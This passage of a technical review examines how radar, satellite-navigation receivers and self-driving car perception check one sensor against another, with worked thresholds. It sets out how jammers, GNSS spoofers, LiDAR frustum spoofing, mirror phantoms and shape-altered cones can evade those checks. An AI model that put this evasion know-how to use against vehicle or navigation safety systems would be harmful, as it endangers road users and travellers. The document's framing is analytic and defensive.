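Noise extends the problem to objects that are merely slender. Li, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithm Designing and Performance Evaluating of Polarization Recognition of Active-Decoys*, calculate how noise affects a quantity of the same type as the determinant. If each of the four measurements has noise power $N$, the error has variance

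$$N\left(|S_{HH}|^2 + |S_{HV}|^2 + |S_{VH}|^2 + |S_{VV}|^2\right) + 2N^2.$$

With $N = 1$ and an SNR of 10 dB averaged over the four measurements, the bracket is 40 and the variance is 42. If the designer lets 1 per cent of rank-1 repeaters pass, the threshold for the determinant's magnitude is about 13.9. A metal sphere, which reflects both polarisations equally, has a determinant of 20, but noise brings the measured value below the threshold about 8 per cent of the time. An object whose vertical echo is 20 dB weaker than its horizontal one has a determinant of 4 and usually fails the test. Its determinant doesn't reach the threshold until the SNR is about 21 dB.

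Li, Wang and colleagues avoid most of this false blanking by rejecting a return only if it fails both the determinant test and the reciprocity test. A wire passes the reciprocity test, so their radar accepts it. They design the radar to wrongly reject at most one real target in 10,000 and to let at most 1 per cent of false targets pass the determinant test.

The share of false targets that the combined rule catches depends on the jammer's antennas. Li, Wang and colleagues define a factor from 0 to 1 that measures how far the jammer departs from reciprocity. They assign 1 to circularly polarised jamming, for which their formulas give a recognition rate of about 97 per cent at a JNR of 10 dB. They assign one half to horizontal or vertical jamming, for which the rate at the same JNR is only about 61 per cent. When the factor is 0, as it is for a faithful repeater with matched antennas, the rule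 almost never rejects the false target. In protecting thin objects, the rule also lets this kind of repeater through, and a jammer's designer can choose to build one in advance. These rates come from theory, not from trials against a working jammer.

### Looking for a family resemblance

Zong and colleagues compare returns with one another rather than judging each separately. Their radar transmits one polarisation, receives two, plots the ratio of vertical to horizontal field for every return and looks for a tight cluster. A jammer that creates many false targets at once sends them all through one transmitting antenna, so they have the same ratio, whereas the ratios of real objects vary with shape and orientation.

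Zong and colleagues studied how real targets behave using measurements of a scale-model missile and two cone-shaped models in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. In a simulated scene with 20 false targets from one jammer, 10 real targets and 10 echoes from clutter, the method separated all 20 false targets from the rest. The scene suits the method well, since the jammer supplied half of all returns. The method detects a jammer only when roughly a fifth of the returns fall in one small cell of the plot, so it would miss one that adds one or two false targets to a busy scene. The measured models' ratios also clustered around zero, because these objects returned little of the perpendicular polarisation. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the risk of false alarms.

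In *Detection method for active false-target based on differences of polarimatric frequency response*, Zong, Chang and colleagues (2015) detect false targets by comparing scattering matrices at different radar frequencies. A real object's matrix changes with frequency because reflections from its various parts combine differently. The antennas determine a repeater's matrix, so it stays nearly the same unless the jammer deliberately varies its polarisation.

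### A jammer with two polarised channels

A repeater can restore the missing rank with a second receiving and transmitting chain. Suppose one chain receives horizontal waves and returns them horizontally at full strength, while the other receives vertical waves and returns them vertically at 0.8 of that strength. The combined matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant 0.8 and perfect reciprocity. It looks like an ordinary target. With cross-connections between the chains, the jammer can produce any 2×2 matrix it wants, provided that it controls the relative strength and phase of the two channels.

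A jammer may be able to fool some radars without knowing the target's full scattering matrix. *Dual-Polarization Radar Deception Jamming Method Based on Joint Fast-Slow-Time Polarization Modulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such jammer. It varies its polarisation from pulse to pulse to follow the spread of ratios seen in real targets, and switches to the opposite polarisation halfway through each pulse. In tests on a learned classifier with a mixture of simulated and measured data, it reduced the rate at which the radar recognised false targets by 35.4 per cent compared with simpler jamming.

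Radar engineers have responded by adding more comparisons. Wu, Zhang and colleagues simulated a polarimetric radar with two receiving stations against a jammer that changes its polarisation. The radar identified every false target but only somewhat over 90 per cent of real ones, so its false blanking rate could approach 10 per cent, about a thousand times the rate that Li, Wang and colleagues allow.

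The radar can also vary its own polarisation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Radar Active Deception Jamming Recognition Method*, simulate a radar whose antenna has an electronically controlled surface that steps through 160 polarisations, one per pulse. The surface affects a real echo twice, on the way out and on the way back. The simulated jammer receives and transmits with fixed polarisation and always replies at the same power, so the surface affects its signal only once, when the radar receives it. Target and jammer returns formed separate clusters for all three polarisation sequences tested. This result depends on the jammer's fixed polarisation and constant power, and a repeater that measures both polarisation components of each incoming pulse could return a signal more like a target's echo.

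### One transmitter posing as many satellites

A satellite-navigation receiver, such as a GPS receiver, measures its distance from at least four satellites to compute its position and the time. A spoofer transmits imitations of the satellites' signals. In the most careful attacks, which resemble range gate pull-off, the spoofer aligns its signals with the genuine ones, raises its power until the receiver follows the imitations, and then gradually shifts the apparent distances. The shifted distances remain consistent with a single position, so the receiver's ordinary internal check, which tests for disagreement among the distances, doesn't detect the attack.

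The directions are harder to imitate. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a single spoofer sends every imitation from one place. Put two antennas a short distance apart, and let $b$ be the vector from one to the other and $s$ a unit vector pointing towards the transmitter. The wave reaches one antenna slightly before the other, and the phase difference is

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\, b \cdot s = \frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\cos\theta,$$

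where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ the distance between the antennas and $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and the line joining them. With $d = 10$ cm and $\lambda = 19$ cm, the wavelength of the main civilian GPS signal, $\Delta\phi$ is about $189^\circ \times \cos\theta$. The table compares four genuine signals with imitations of them from one spoofer at $\theta = 60^\circ$.

| Satellite | Its angle $\theta$ | Phase difference, genuine | Phase difference, spoofed |
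|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30° | 164° | 95° |
| B | 60° | 95° | 95° |
| C | 90° | 0° | 95° |
| D | 120° | −95° | 95° |

The spoofer can choose the phase of each false signal, but that phase appears at both antennas and cancels in the difference. Cables and receiver clocks add an unknown offset that is the same for every satellite, so the receiver can compare the phase differences with one another without needing their true values. Two genuine satellites can lie at the same angle to the line between the antennas, so a single matching pair is weak evidence of spoofing, but a match across six or seven satellites is very unlikely without a spoofer.

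### A field test on a yacht

*GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, by Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, describes a 2014 test of such a detector aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The detector used two antennas mounted 14 cm apart. Its software fitted two models to the measured phase differences, one in which all signals come from a single direction and one in which they come from the satellites' directions. It raised an alarm when the single-direction model fitted sufficiently better.

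In the main test, the spoofer imitated the seven satellites that the detector was tracking, with an average of 10.4 dB more power than the real signals. It began transmitting 196.1 seconds into the recording, and the phase differences converged almost at once. When Psiaki and colleagues reprocessed the recording with five checks per second, the alarm came at 196.4 seconds. The spoofer only began moving the false position at 321.5 seconds, and the detector warned the crew before that position was 50 metres off. The ship's own receiver later reported an impossible voyage towards Libya at up to 900 knots.

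A slightly weaker attack was harder to detect. The false signals were on average 9.2 dB stronger than the genuine ones, but only about 3 dB stronger on two of the satellites, and interference between the two sets of signals made the phase differences swing widely. The detector crossed its alarm threshold only intermittently for more than two minutes, until the spoofer had begun to pull the false signals away from the real ones. This attack also failed to capture the ship's receiver, so the intermittent alarm did no harm. A stronger attack is more likely to capture the receiver, but it also gives the detector a cleaner signal to test.

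The detector had a more serious weakness against attacks that imitated only some of the satellites. When the spoofer imitated seven of the nine visible satellites, the detector lost track of the signals, then raised the alarm after finding them again. When the spoofer imitated only four, the detector missed the attack, even though the ship's receiver reported a false altitude. The two models assumed that the signals were either all genuine or all false, so neither fitted a mixture.

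Ten years later, Stanford researchers tested a related method on spoofing at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where public agencies transmit interference for research. In *Protection Levels Against Spoofing Using Dual Antennas*, Blanch, Lo and colleagues (2025) used antennas about 20 metres apart. Their test finds the position and orientation that best fit the distances measured at both antennas, then adds up the squared mismatches, weighted by the expected noise. It compares this sum with a threshold that the designer sets from an acceptable rate of false alarms. In the September 2024 data, the test detected every large position error that the spoofer caused. Blanch and colleagues assume a single transmitter, and they consider partial capture much harder to detect from carrier phases without too many false alarms. Many aircraft already carry two navigation antennas, but their electronics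 cannot yet easily compare the measurements from both.

### Several spoofing transmitters

An attacker with a second transmitter can defeat a test that only checks whether all the signals come from the same direction. If imitations of A and B come from 60 degrees and imitations of C and D from 100 degrees, the phase differences are 95, 95, −33 and −33 degrees. These are not all equal, but they are still far from the genuine pattern. *A New GNSS Spoofing Detection Method Using Two Antennas* detects this mismatch by fitting a line between the antennas, whose length is known, to the measurements and testing the remaining error. The fit has three unknowns, two for the line's orientation and one for the common offset, so it needs at least four signals and becomes more reliable with more.

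With more antennas, the receiver can check the actual directions of the signals. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) describes a receiver that estimates each signal's direction and compares pairs of signals with the almanac, the published data on satellite orbits, without needing to know its own position. An attacker could pass this check by placing a transmitter on the line between the receiver and each satellite he imitates. If the receiver moves, the transmitters have to move with it, because the satellites are so distant that their directions barely change.

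The attacker has another option that needs fewer transmitters but much more precision. Let two spoofing antennas send $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the receiver's two antennas pick up $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \end{pmatrix} = G \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $G$ describes the four paths between the attacker's two antennas and the receiver's two. If it has rank 2, the attacker can invert it and choose the phase difference for each false satellite separately. He has to know $G$ accurately, because a one-centimetre error in a path length shifts the phase by 19 degrees. Inside GNSS's *A Multi-Antenna Defense* calls a spoofer with several phase-controlled antennas "possible but technically difficult".

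### What the attacker has to control

The same equation describes a jammer with two polarised channels, but the attacker's task is easier. The horizontal and vertical signals travel the same path to the radar, so the attacker does not have to know the path length to the centimetre. A second polarised channel needs only better equipment on the aircraft, while a second spoofing antenna also has to be in a precisely known place relative to the victim. By this reasoning, a determined attacker should find a polarisation test easier to defeat than a pair of antennas.

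In both cases, an attacker with one channel can choose the signal's power, delay, frequency and content. Those choices affect both of the defender's measurements together, so they cancel when the two are compared, as the jammer's power does in the gain-ratio test. The antennas' geometry or the object's scattering determines the remaining relation between the measurements. To change that relation, the attacker needs another independent channel or a different position. Each antenna the defender adds raises the number of channels needed to imitate an arbitrary pattern.

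Placing the defender's receivers far apart can help for the same reason. A real aircraft reflects differently towards two widely separated radars, while false targets from one jammer look nearly alike, with a correlation close to 1. *Cooperative Anti-Deception Jamming in a Distributed Multiple-Radar System under Registration Errors* therefore treats a return as false when it correlates strongly with several others across the radars. As with the cluster of polarisation ratios, this pattern appears only when the jammer creates several false targets.

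A relation can also depend on something the attacker cannot know in time. A car on an ordinary road moves up and down by centimetres, and this movement changes the phase of the genuine satellite signals it receives. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes a detector that compares the phase with the movement recorded by an inexpensive motion sensor. In tests on data from a drive in Austin, Texas, the detector found simulated worst-case attacks within two seconds. To pass this test, a spoofer would have to predict each bump before the car reached it, or measure the car's movement to the centimetre and correct its signals almost instantly.

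## Checking a camera, LiDAR or radar against another sensor

A self-driving car usually carries cameras, radar and laser-based LiDAR, which sense the same road in physically different ways. If the car acts on what a learned detector finds in the camera image, the camera and its detector are the main channel, and a radar or LiDAR can be the second. This second sensor is the closest counterpart in AI systems to the auxiliary antenna of a sidelobe blanker. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls checking one sensor against another "sensor corroboration" and recommends it as a defense against attacks on sensors.

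Comparing different kinds of sensor takes more preparation than comparing the two antennas of a sidelobe blanker, which produce the same kind of number for the same interval of distance. A camera produces coloured pixels, while a radar produces a few points with distances and speeds, so a program must first work out which pixels and points belong to the same object.

### Aligning the sensors and matching objects

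The sensors sit in different places on the car and point in slightly different directions, so engineers calibrate them in advance. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first use images of a checkerboard to determine how the camera's lens projects and distorts a scene, then estimate each sensor's position and orientation relative to the others. The software can then calculate where a LiDAR or radar point should appear in the image. If the estimated orientation is off by half a degree, a point 40 m away lands about 35 cm to the side of its true position.

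The measurements also have to refer to the same moment. A LiDAR that rotates ten times a second takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan, and a car approaching at 20 metres per second moves 2 m in that time. *CATS-V2V* (2025), which presents a dataset recorded by cooperating vehicles, reports the resulting mismatch. When the software paired camera images and LiDAR scans by their timestamps alone, the two outlines of an object overlapped by at least half in only 39 per cent of cases. Pairing each object with the nearest camera image in time raised this to 59 per cent. By that measure, a check that required an overlap of one half would still fail to match about four genuine objects in ten.

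Each sensor's software produces a list of objects. In *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system that detects pedestrians and cyclists, every list has a timestamp, and every object on it has a position, a size, a class and a confidence. A program can pair each camera object with the nearest LiDAR or radar object within some maximum distance. It can then check whether the second sensor found anything there, and whether the two objects' positions, speeds and classes agree.

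Class is the hardest of these to compare because a radar point has no label, but an object's movement gives some evidence of its class. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues) describes PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether an object's track fits its label. For example, an object that a camera model labels as a pedestrian should not travel at 80 km/h.

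### How large a shift passes the check

For position, the check needs a threshold that allows for ordinary measurement errors. Let $r$ be the difference between the two sensors' distances to an object, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of their errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the normalised difference is

$$d^2 = \frac{r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}.$$

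With Gaussian errors and no attack, $d^2$ exceeds 6.63 in 1 per cent of comparisons, which is the false blanking rate of a system that raises an alarm above that value.

Suppose the camera's distance estimate has a typical error of 2 m and the radar's has one of 0.3 m. The denominator is then 4 + 0.09 = 4.09. If the camera model places a car at 48 m and the radar places it at 40 m,

$$d^2 = \frac{8^2}{4.09} \approx 15.6,$$

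and the system raises an alarm. The threshold corresponds to a difference of $\sqrt{6.63 \times 4.09} \approx 5.2$ m, so an attacker who shifts the camera's estimate by less than about 5 m will usually pass. Random errors blur this limit. A single comparison catches a 3 m shift 14 per cent of the time, a 5 m shift 46 per cent of the time and an 8 m shift 92 per cent of the time.

A radar with no error would only lower the limit from 5.21 to 5.15 m, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the camera. If the main channel were a LiDAR with an error of 0.1 m, the same radar would expose shifts of more than about 0.8 m. Averaging over four camera images with independent errors would lower the limit to about 2.6 m. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that misjudges a car's distance in one image tends to misjudge it in the next.

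A false blanking rate of one per cent is also too high for a car. With 20 objects in view and ten comparisons a second, the system would raise two false alarms every second. To reduce that to one an hour, the designer has to set the threshold at a difference of almost 10 m. A sidelobe blanker has an easier task because the ratio of its antennas' gains differs by a factor of a thousand or more between the two directions it separates, at least before noise.

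If the camera model supplies $\sigma_1$, the check has a further weakness, because an attack that makes the model less certain also loosens the check. For example, if the stated error doubles to 4 m, the limit at 1 per cent false blanking grows to about 10 m. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a sensor under attack may instead report a wrong value with high confidence. They suggest dividing the difference in depth by the sum of the two uncertainties, a measure much like $d^2$, but have not tested it.

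The calculation also assumes that the attacker controls only one sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes simulated attacks that falsify camera and LiDAR data together so that the two agree.

### Objects that only one sensor detects

When the second sensor detects nothing, the system can't calculate $r$ and has to decide whether the absence is suspicious. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often this happens without an attack. They recorded which sensors had detected each of about 400,000 real objects from three public driving datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks.

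A rule that discards every camera object without a LiDAR counterpart would therefore discard at least one genuine cone in six. Waiting for several scans probably wouldn't solve the problem. Cao and colleagues found that the difference depends on the type of object regardless of range, so if LiDAR misses a cone once, it will probably miss it again. If LiDAR missed cones at random, three misses in a row would occur only 0.5 per cent of the time.

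The rate also varies with distance and direction. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 m, where designers usually trust LiDAR. Detection relied more on LiDAR behind the vehicle than in front of it. A designer can set a separate threshold for each combination, but an attacker can exploit the lenient ones. If the system accepts cones that only the camera detects, because LiDAR often misses real ones, it will also accept false cones that fool the camera.

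### Why fusion is not a check

Many perception systems already combine several sensors. Zhou and colleagues tested whether combining camera and radar makes a separate check unnecessary. They ran five published fusion models on nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives, and corrupted one sensor's data at a time. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate scene depth.

The eight camera corruptions were three kinds of blur that resemble a dirty lens, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The motion blur imitated an attack in which sound disturbs the camera's image stabiliser. The three radar corruptions changed the measured distances, added ghost points or removed real ones.

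The table gives results for four of the models. For detection models, it gives mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more real objects and adds fewer false ones. For depth models, it gives the mean error in metres, so higher is worse. Some models had different starting values in the camera and radar tests, so only the change within each cell is meaningful.

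| Model | Measure | Mild vertical motion blur | Ghost points, 50% of the original number | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP | 0.363 → 0.290 | 0.380 → 0.372 | 0.380 → 0.370 |
| CRN | mAP | 0.473 → 0.407 | 0.575 → 0.537 | 0.575 → 0.559 |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | 2.04 → 7.16 | 2.04 → 2.07 | 2.04 → 2.09 |
| DORN | Depth error | 2.38 → 4.87 | 2.26 → 2.29 | 2.26 → 2.31 |

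The table shows the weakest of the three blur settings that Zhou and colleagues tried. That blur cut RADIANT's mAP by a fifth and raised Cam&mmWave's depth error by 251 per cent, even though the radar data were intact. Removing most of the radar points had almost no effect.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these models use their inputs. A camera image has information for every pixel, whereas a radar provides a small number of points, so the models rely mainly on image features. The detection models typically propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that fit a proposal. They also give little weight to low-confidence radar points.

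This filtering limits the harm that false radar points can do, but it reverses the roles in a sidelobe blanker, where the second channel can block the main one. These models use the camera to select radar points, and they raise no alarm when they discard a point that contradicts the image. If an attacker corrupts the image, the discarded points may be the correct ones.

The corruptions all followed fixed procedures and were not optimised against a particular model. An attacker who computed the most harmful change to either sensor's data could probably do more damage, so the small effect of the radar corruptions does not show that the models would withstand a deliberate radar attack.

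In some fused systems, LiDAR matters more than the camera. Shahriar and colleagues delayed one sensor's data in systems that combine the two. Delaying LiDAR by a single scan cut the mAP for cars by up to 88.5 per cent. The camera mattered more in a system that tracks objects over time, where delaying it by three images lowered tracking accuracy by 73 per cent. The attack requires access to the car's internal network, but it uses only genuine measurements. It could also be hard to detect with a position check. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a delay of one scan shifts a car by 2 m, well inside the 5.2 m tolerance calculated above.

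*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested how attacks on cameras affect a whole vehicle in simulated driving. The attacks targeted two driving programs that combine cameras with LiDAR, Transfuser and Interfuser, and left the LiDAR data untouched. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every camera image reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, with 11 collisions, and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only one image in eleven still reduced Transfuser's score to 36.

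These results come from a single 1.1 km route, and repeated runs vary. Interfuser scored better than its baseline in some runs under milder attacks, so only the largest changes are informative. Those changes still show that an accurate LiDAR does not protect a program that was not built to compare LiDAR and camera data.

### Detectors that do compare

A direct comparison can work very well against crude attacks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared LiDAR with a pair of cameras. An object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and this offset, the disparity $\delta$, gives its distance:

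$$z = \frac{f\,b}{\delta},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the distance between the cameras. The program computes a disparity for every pixel from the two images and another from the LiDAR points that fall on the same pixels. It counts a pixel as inconsistent if the two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5 per cent. It raises an alarm when the share of inconsistent pixels exceeds a threshold.

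Zhang and colleagues set this threshold from 1,000 real recordings without attacks. The inconsistent share was below 20 per cent in most of these recordings and above 25 per cent in most attacks. With a threshold that no normal recording exceeded, the program detected 99.46 per cent of attacks. Allowing a false alarm rate of 1 per cent raised detection to 99.89 per cent. A simpler method that matched whole objects between the camera and LiDAR detected only 60 to 65 per cent, because many of the attacks did not cover an object completely.

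However, the simulated attacks were large. One inserted a false block 2.5 m wide at a distance of 6 to 10 m, and another added a bright spot at least as tall as the image. A pedestrian 20 m away covers roughly 0.25 per cent of such an image, so a false pedestrian would barely change the share of inconsistent pixels, even if all its pixels were inconsistent.

The 3-pixel tolerance also allows larger depth errors at greater distances. In the KITTI dataset, which Zhang and colleagues used, the cameras are about 54 cm apart and the focal length is about 720 pixels. An object at 10 m can therefore appear anywhere between 9.3 and 10.8 m without counting as inconsistent, and an object at 40 m can appear anywhere between 31 and 58 m.

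Sahu and colleagues built AD², a detector that uses only cameras. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A neural network reduces each image to 64 numbers. A second stage looks for relations between the three views, and a third looks for changes between the two moments. AD² then labels the input as normal, blurred by sound, distorted by electromagnetic interference, or altered with small pixel changes that make object detectors report objects that aren't there.

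AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples from a driving simulator, including 1,780 normal ones. If the samples are independent, the true false alarm rate is below about 0.17 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At 20 images a second, a rate of 0.17 per cent would mean about two false alarms a minute.

AD² was trained on examples of the same three attacks, and Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. It is also unclear how much the comparison contributes to detection. The attacks affected all three cameras, so the detector could have learned to recognise the marks that each attack leaves on a single image. An ordinary measure of sharpness, which does not compare images, also found every blurred sample. A sticker on a road sign would be a different kind of test because all three cameras would show the same sticker in both images, and the views would agree.

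Overlapping cameras share the same physics, which limits how well one can check another. The same problem can arise between a camera and a LiDAR. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) created false obstacles with flat mirrors that cost about 60 dollars in total. A laser pulse strikes the mirror, continues to a real object and returns by the same route. The LiDAR calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 10 m away and the object is 8 m from the mirror, a copy of the object appears 18 m away, behind the mirror. In one test, such a copy caused a real vehicle to brake.

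An ordinary camera may be a poor second channel here because the mirror also reflects visible light, so the camera may record the same car in the mirror. Yahia and colleagues suggest a thermal camera, which would show no warm vehicle at the false position. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) notes that hot surroundings, rain, a dirty lens or a small or distant mirror would weaken this test.

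MirrorGuard checks LiDAR data against the physics of reflection. Every false point must lie in a direction that passes through the mirror. A mirror is opaque, so the LiDAR cannot directly detect anything behind it. The two reflections also make the false object darker than its surroundings. MirrorGuard looks for large flat surfaces and removes points that meet these conditions over several scans.

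On nine real recordings of the attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.31 per cent of the false vehicle's points and kept 99.99 per cent of the other points. It covers only flat, stationary mirrors large enough for the LiDAR to recognise as surfaces. Bouferroum and colleagues also trained five published learned detectors on simulated mirrors, but on the real recordings these removed far more genuine points than false ones. That result is a reason for caution about AD², whose perfect score comes entirely from a simulator.

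### Depth and infrared in face recognition

Checking one sensor against another is easier in face recognition. A system that unlocks a door from a colour image may accept a good photograph of the right person. In a depth image, the photograph is flat, while the tip of a real nose is several centimetres closer to the camera than the ears. A phone screen replaying a video looks almost blank in infrared. A rigid mask has a realistic shape, but it usually reflects infrared differently from skin and is cooler than a face.

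The check is also easier here because there is one face, close to the sensors and nearly still, so the system does not have to match objects between lists or correct for movement. False blanking only makes the user try again, whereas a car that brakes for a false alarm may cause a collision.

### Meaning that only the camera can read

Each of these checks compares a quantity that both sensors can measure. Radar and LiDAR can check whether an object exists, how far away it is and how it moves, but they can't normally read what is printed on it. According to Zhou and colleagues, cameras capture colour, texture and lane markings, while radar measures distance and speed. Shahriar and colleagues likewise list the lack of texture as a weakness of LiDAR.

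Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that the camera model reads it as a speed limit. The LiDAR finds a flat plate on a pole where the camera model places the sign. Both sensors measure it as stationary and 30 m away, so $d^2$ is close to zero and the check passes. A more accurate camera or LiDAR would only confirm the sign's position more firmly. At close range, a detailed LiDAR scan might show that the plate has eight sides, which would expose this deception, but it could not distinguish a 30 limit from an 80 limit on identical round plates.

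A traffic light is even harder to check with LiDAR because its shape stays the same when its colour changes. When Sahu and colleagues blurred every camera image in a simulation, Transfuser ran three red lights while its LiDAR worked normally. The LiDAR data could have helped it avoid some of its 11 collisions, but they didn't show the colour of the lights.

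## False objects that several sensors accept

A false object passes a cross-sensor check only if the sensors agree about it, but an attacker may not have to attack all of them. If a real car is in view, false LiDAR points in the right place can make the camera seem to confirm an object that isn't there.

### False points in line with a real car

A LiDAR spoofer works much like a repeater jammer, but with laser pulses, and its delay sets the distance at which a false point appears. Researchers first used this to place a false car a few metres ahead of a vehicle that relied on LiDAR alone. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on four programs that combine LiDAR with a camera. Three generally accepted the false car less than 5 per cent of the time, because nothing in the image matched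 it. The fourth accepted it more often, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

Hallyburton and colleagues then placed the false points behind or in front of a real car. An image shows an object's direction but doesn't directly give its distance, so the car's outline in the image corresponds to a pyramid of space that widens with distance from the camera. Any LiDAR point inside that pyramid falls within the outline. The attack is called the frustum attack, after the geometrical term for a section of such a pyramid.

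In one example, a real car 25 m away produced 238 LiDAR points. The attack added 20 points about 7 m behind it, and a fusion program reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. This program allows only one object per outline, so the false object replaced the real car. Like a false target in a radar's main lobe, the false points are accepted because their direction is right and only their distance is wrong.

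Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on recorded drives, against the four fusion programs and three that use only LiDAR. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them anywhere from 10 m in front of the real car to 30 m behind it. When the real car was 15 to 40 m away, nearly 100 per cent of cars were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of number and distance produced a false object. The success rate of a single attempt could be much lower. If each combination had a 5 per cent chance of working and the attacker could try 100 independent ones, 99.4 per cent of cars would still count as attackable.

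A test with a tracker suggests that single attempts can also succeed often. The tracker in a car's software follows objects over time and ignores measurements that don't fit their tracks. Hallyburton and colleagues built one with a threshold test of the same type as $d^2$ in the previous section, set to reject 1 per cent of genuine measurements. At a simulated junction, they injected ten clusters of points over two seconds, so that a car 35 m away seemed to accelerate towards the victim. Eight of the clusters passed both the fusion program and the tracker, and the tracker then predicted a collision in about a second. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second gradually pulled an existing track away from the real car, much as range gate pull-off does in radar. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up towards a car that had not moved ahead.

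The attacker needs to know the real car's approximate position and have a place in line with it, for example on another vehicle in the same lane. He doesn't need to know anything about the software. In a physical test, a spoofer behind a target car moved a cluster of false points nearer and farther in a real LiDAR's data. The LiDAR and the spoofer were both stationary, so the test did not show that an attacker can keep a laser aimed at a moving victim.

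A solid object blocks the laser, so the LiDAR should record few points behind it. Some defences check for this shadow. CARLO rejects objects that too many laser pulses seem to pass through, but 92 to 100 per cent of successful frustum attacks also passed CARLO, because the real car already casts a shadow there. ShadowCatcher, which checks the shadow's shape, caught 10 to 42 per cent of attacks on the fusion programs but also rejected 64 to 97 per cent of real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild both defences, and their version of ShadowCatcher did worse than originally reported. By adding points behind a real car 50 m away, they also made CARLO reject the car in more than 40 per cent of attempts, much as a jammer can trigger blanking on purpose.

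Comparing distances is more promising than comparing directions. A camera model can estimate a car's distance from cues such as its apparent size. With the typical camera error of 2 m assumed earlier and a LiDAR error of 0.1 m, comparing the two distances would detect a 7 m shift about 82 per cent of the time at 1 per cent false blanking. Two cameras can also measure the distance. For the KITTI camera pair described earlier, objects at 25 and 32 m differ in disparity by 3.4 pixels, just over the 3-pixel tolerance, but objects at 35 and 45 m differ by only 2.5. A check that requires a large share of the image to disagree would miss 20 false points regardless of their disparity. Radar would separately measure the real car's distance and speed, so the attacker would have to falsify those readings too.

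An attacker can fool some fusion programs without making the sensors agree, as *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) showed by attacking them through the camera alone. Yet *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, found that researchers often recommend fusion as a remedy without testing it. Only seven of those studies attacked fused systems, three through a single sensor and four through coordinated attacks on several sensors.

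### One object for two sensors

An attacker can also leave an object on the road that both sensors measure correctly but both models misinterpret. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did this with a traffic cone, aiming to hide an object rather than create a false one. If neither the camera model nor the LiDAR model detects the object, a check that compares their lists of detected objects finds no disagreement.

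Unlike a sticker, a change of shape affects both sensors, because it moves the LiDAR points and alters how the object looks in the camera image. Cao, Wang and colleagues simulated what both sensors would record from a digital model of an ordinary cone. They computed how small movements of the cone's surface would change the two detection models' scores, then adjusted the shape step by step until neither model detected the cone. No point on the surface moved more than 2 cm along any axis. In a survey, 105 people judged the altered cone to look as innocent as the original.

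The tests used two LiDAR models and two camera models from open-source driving software in 100 recorded road scenes. An object counted as hidden only if both the LiDAR model and the camera model missed it. The attack hid the cone in every scene and a toy car, the hardest of the three objects to hide, in at least 91 per cent of scenes. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes, so the result depends on the calculated shape.

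To design the object, an attacker needs the parameters of both models, and images and LiDAR scans of the chosen road. However, an object designed against one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75 per cent of the time, so an attacker who can study similar software may not need the victim's exact version. After printing the object, he doesn't have to aim or synchronise anything.

The physical tests were more limited. Cao, Wang and colleagues drove a vehicle with a LiDAR around a printed 75 cm cube, and the model detected the cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. They tested both sensors together only in miniature, with an altered cone at less than a sixth of full size. Both models missed this cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20. Those positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 m on a real road, less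 than the roughly 7 m a car needs to brake from 25 miles per hour. The evidence for greater distances comes from simulation, where the attack's success rate stayed above 95 per cent between 5 and 35 m. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

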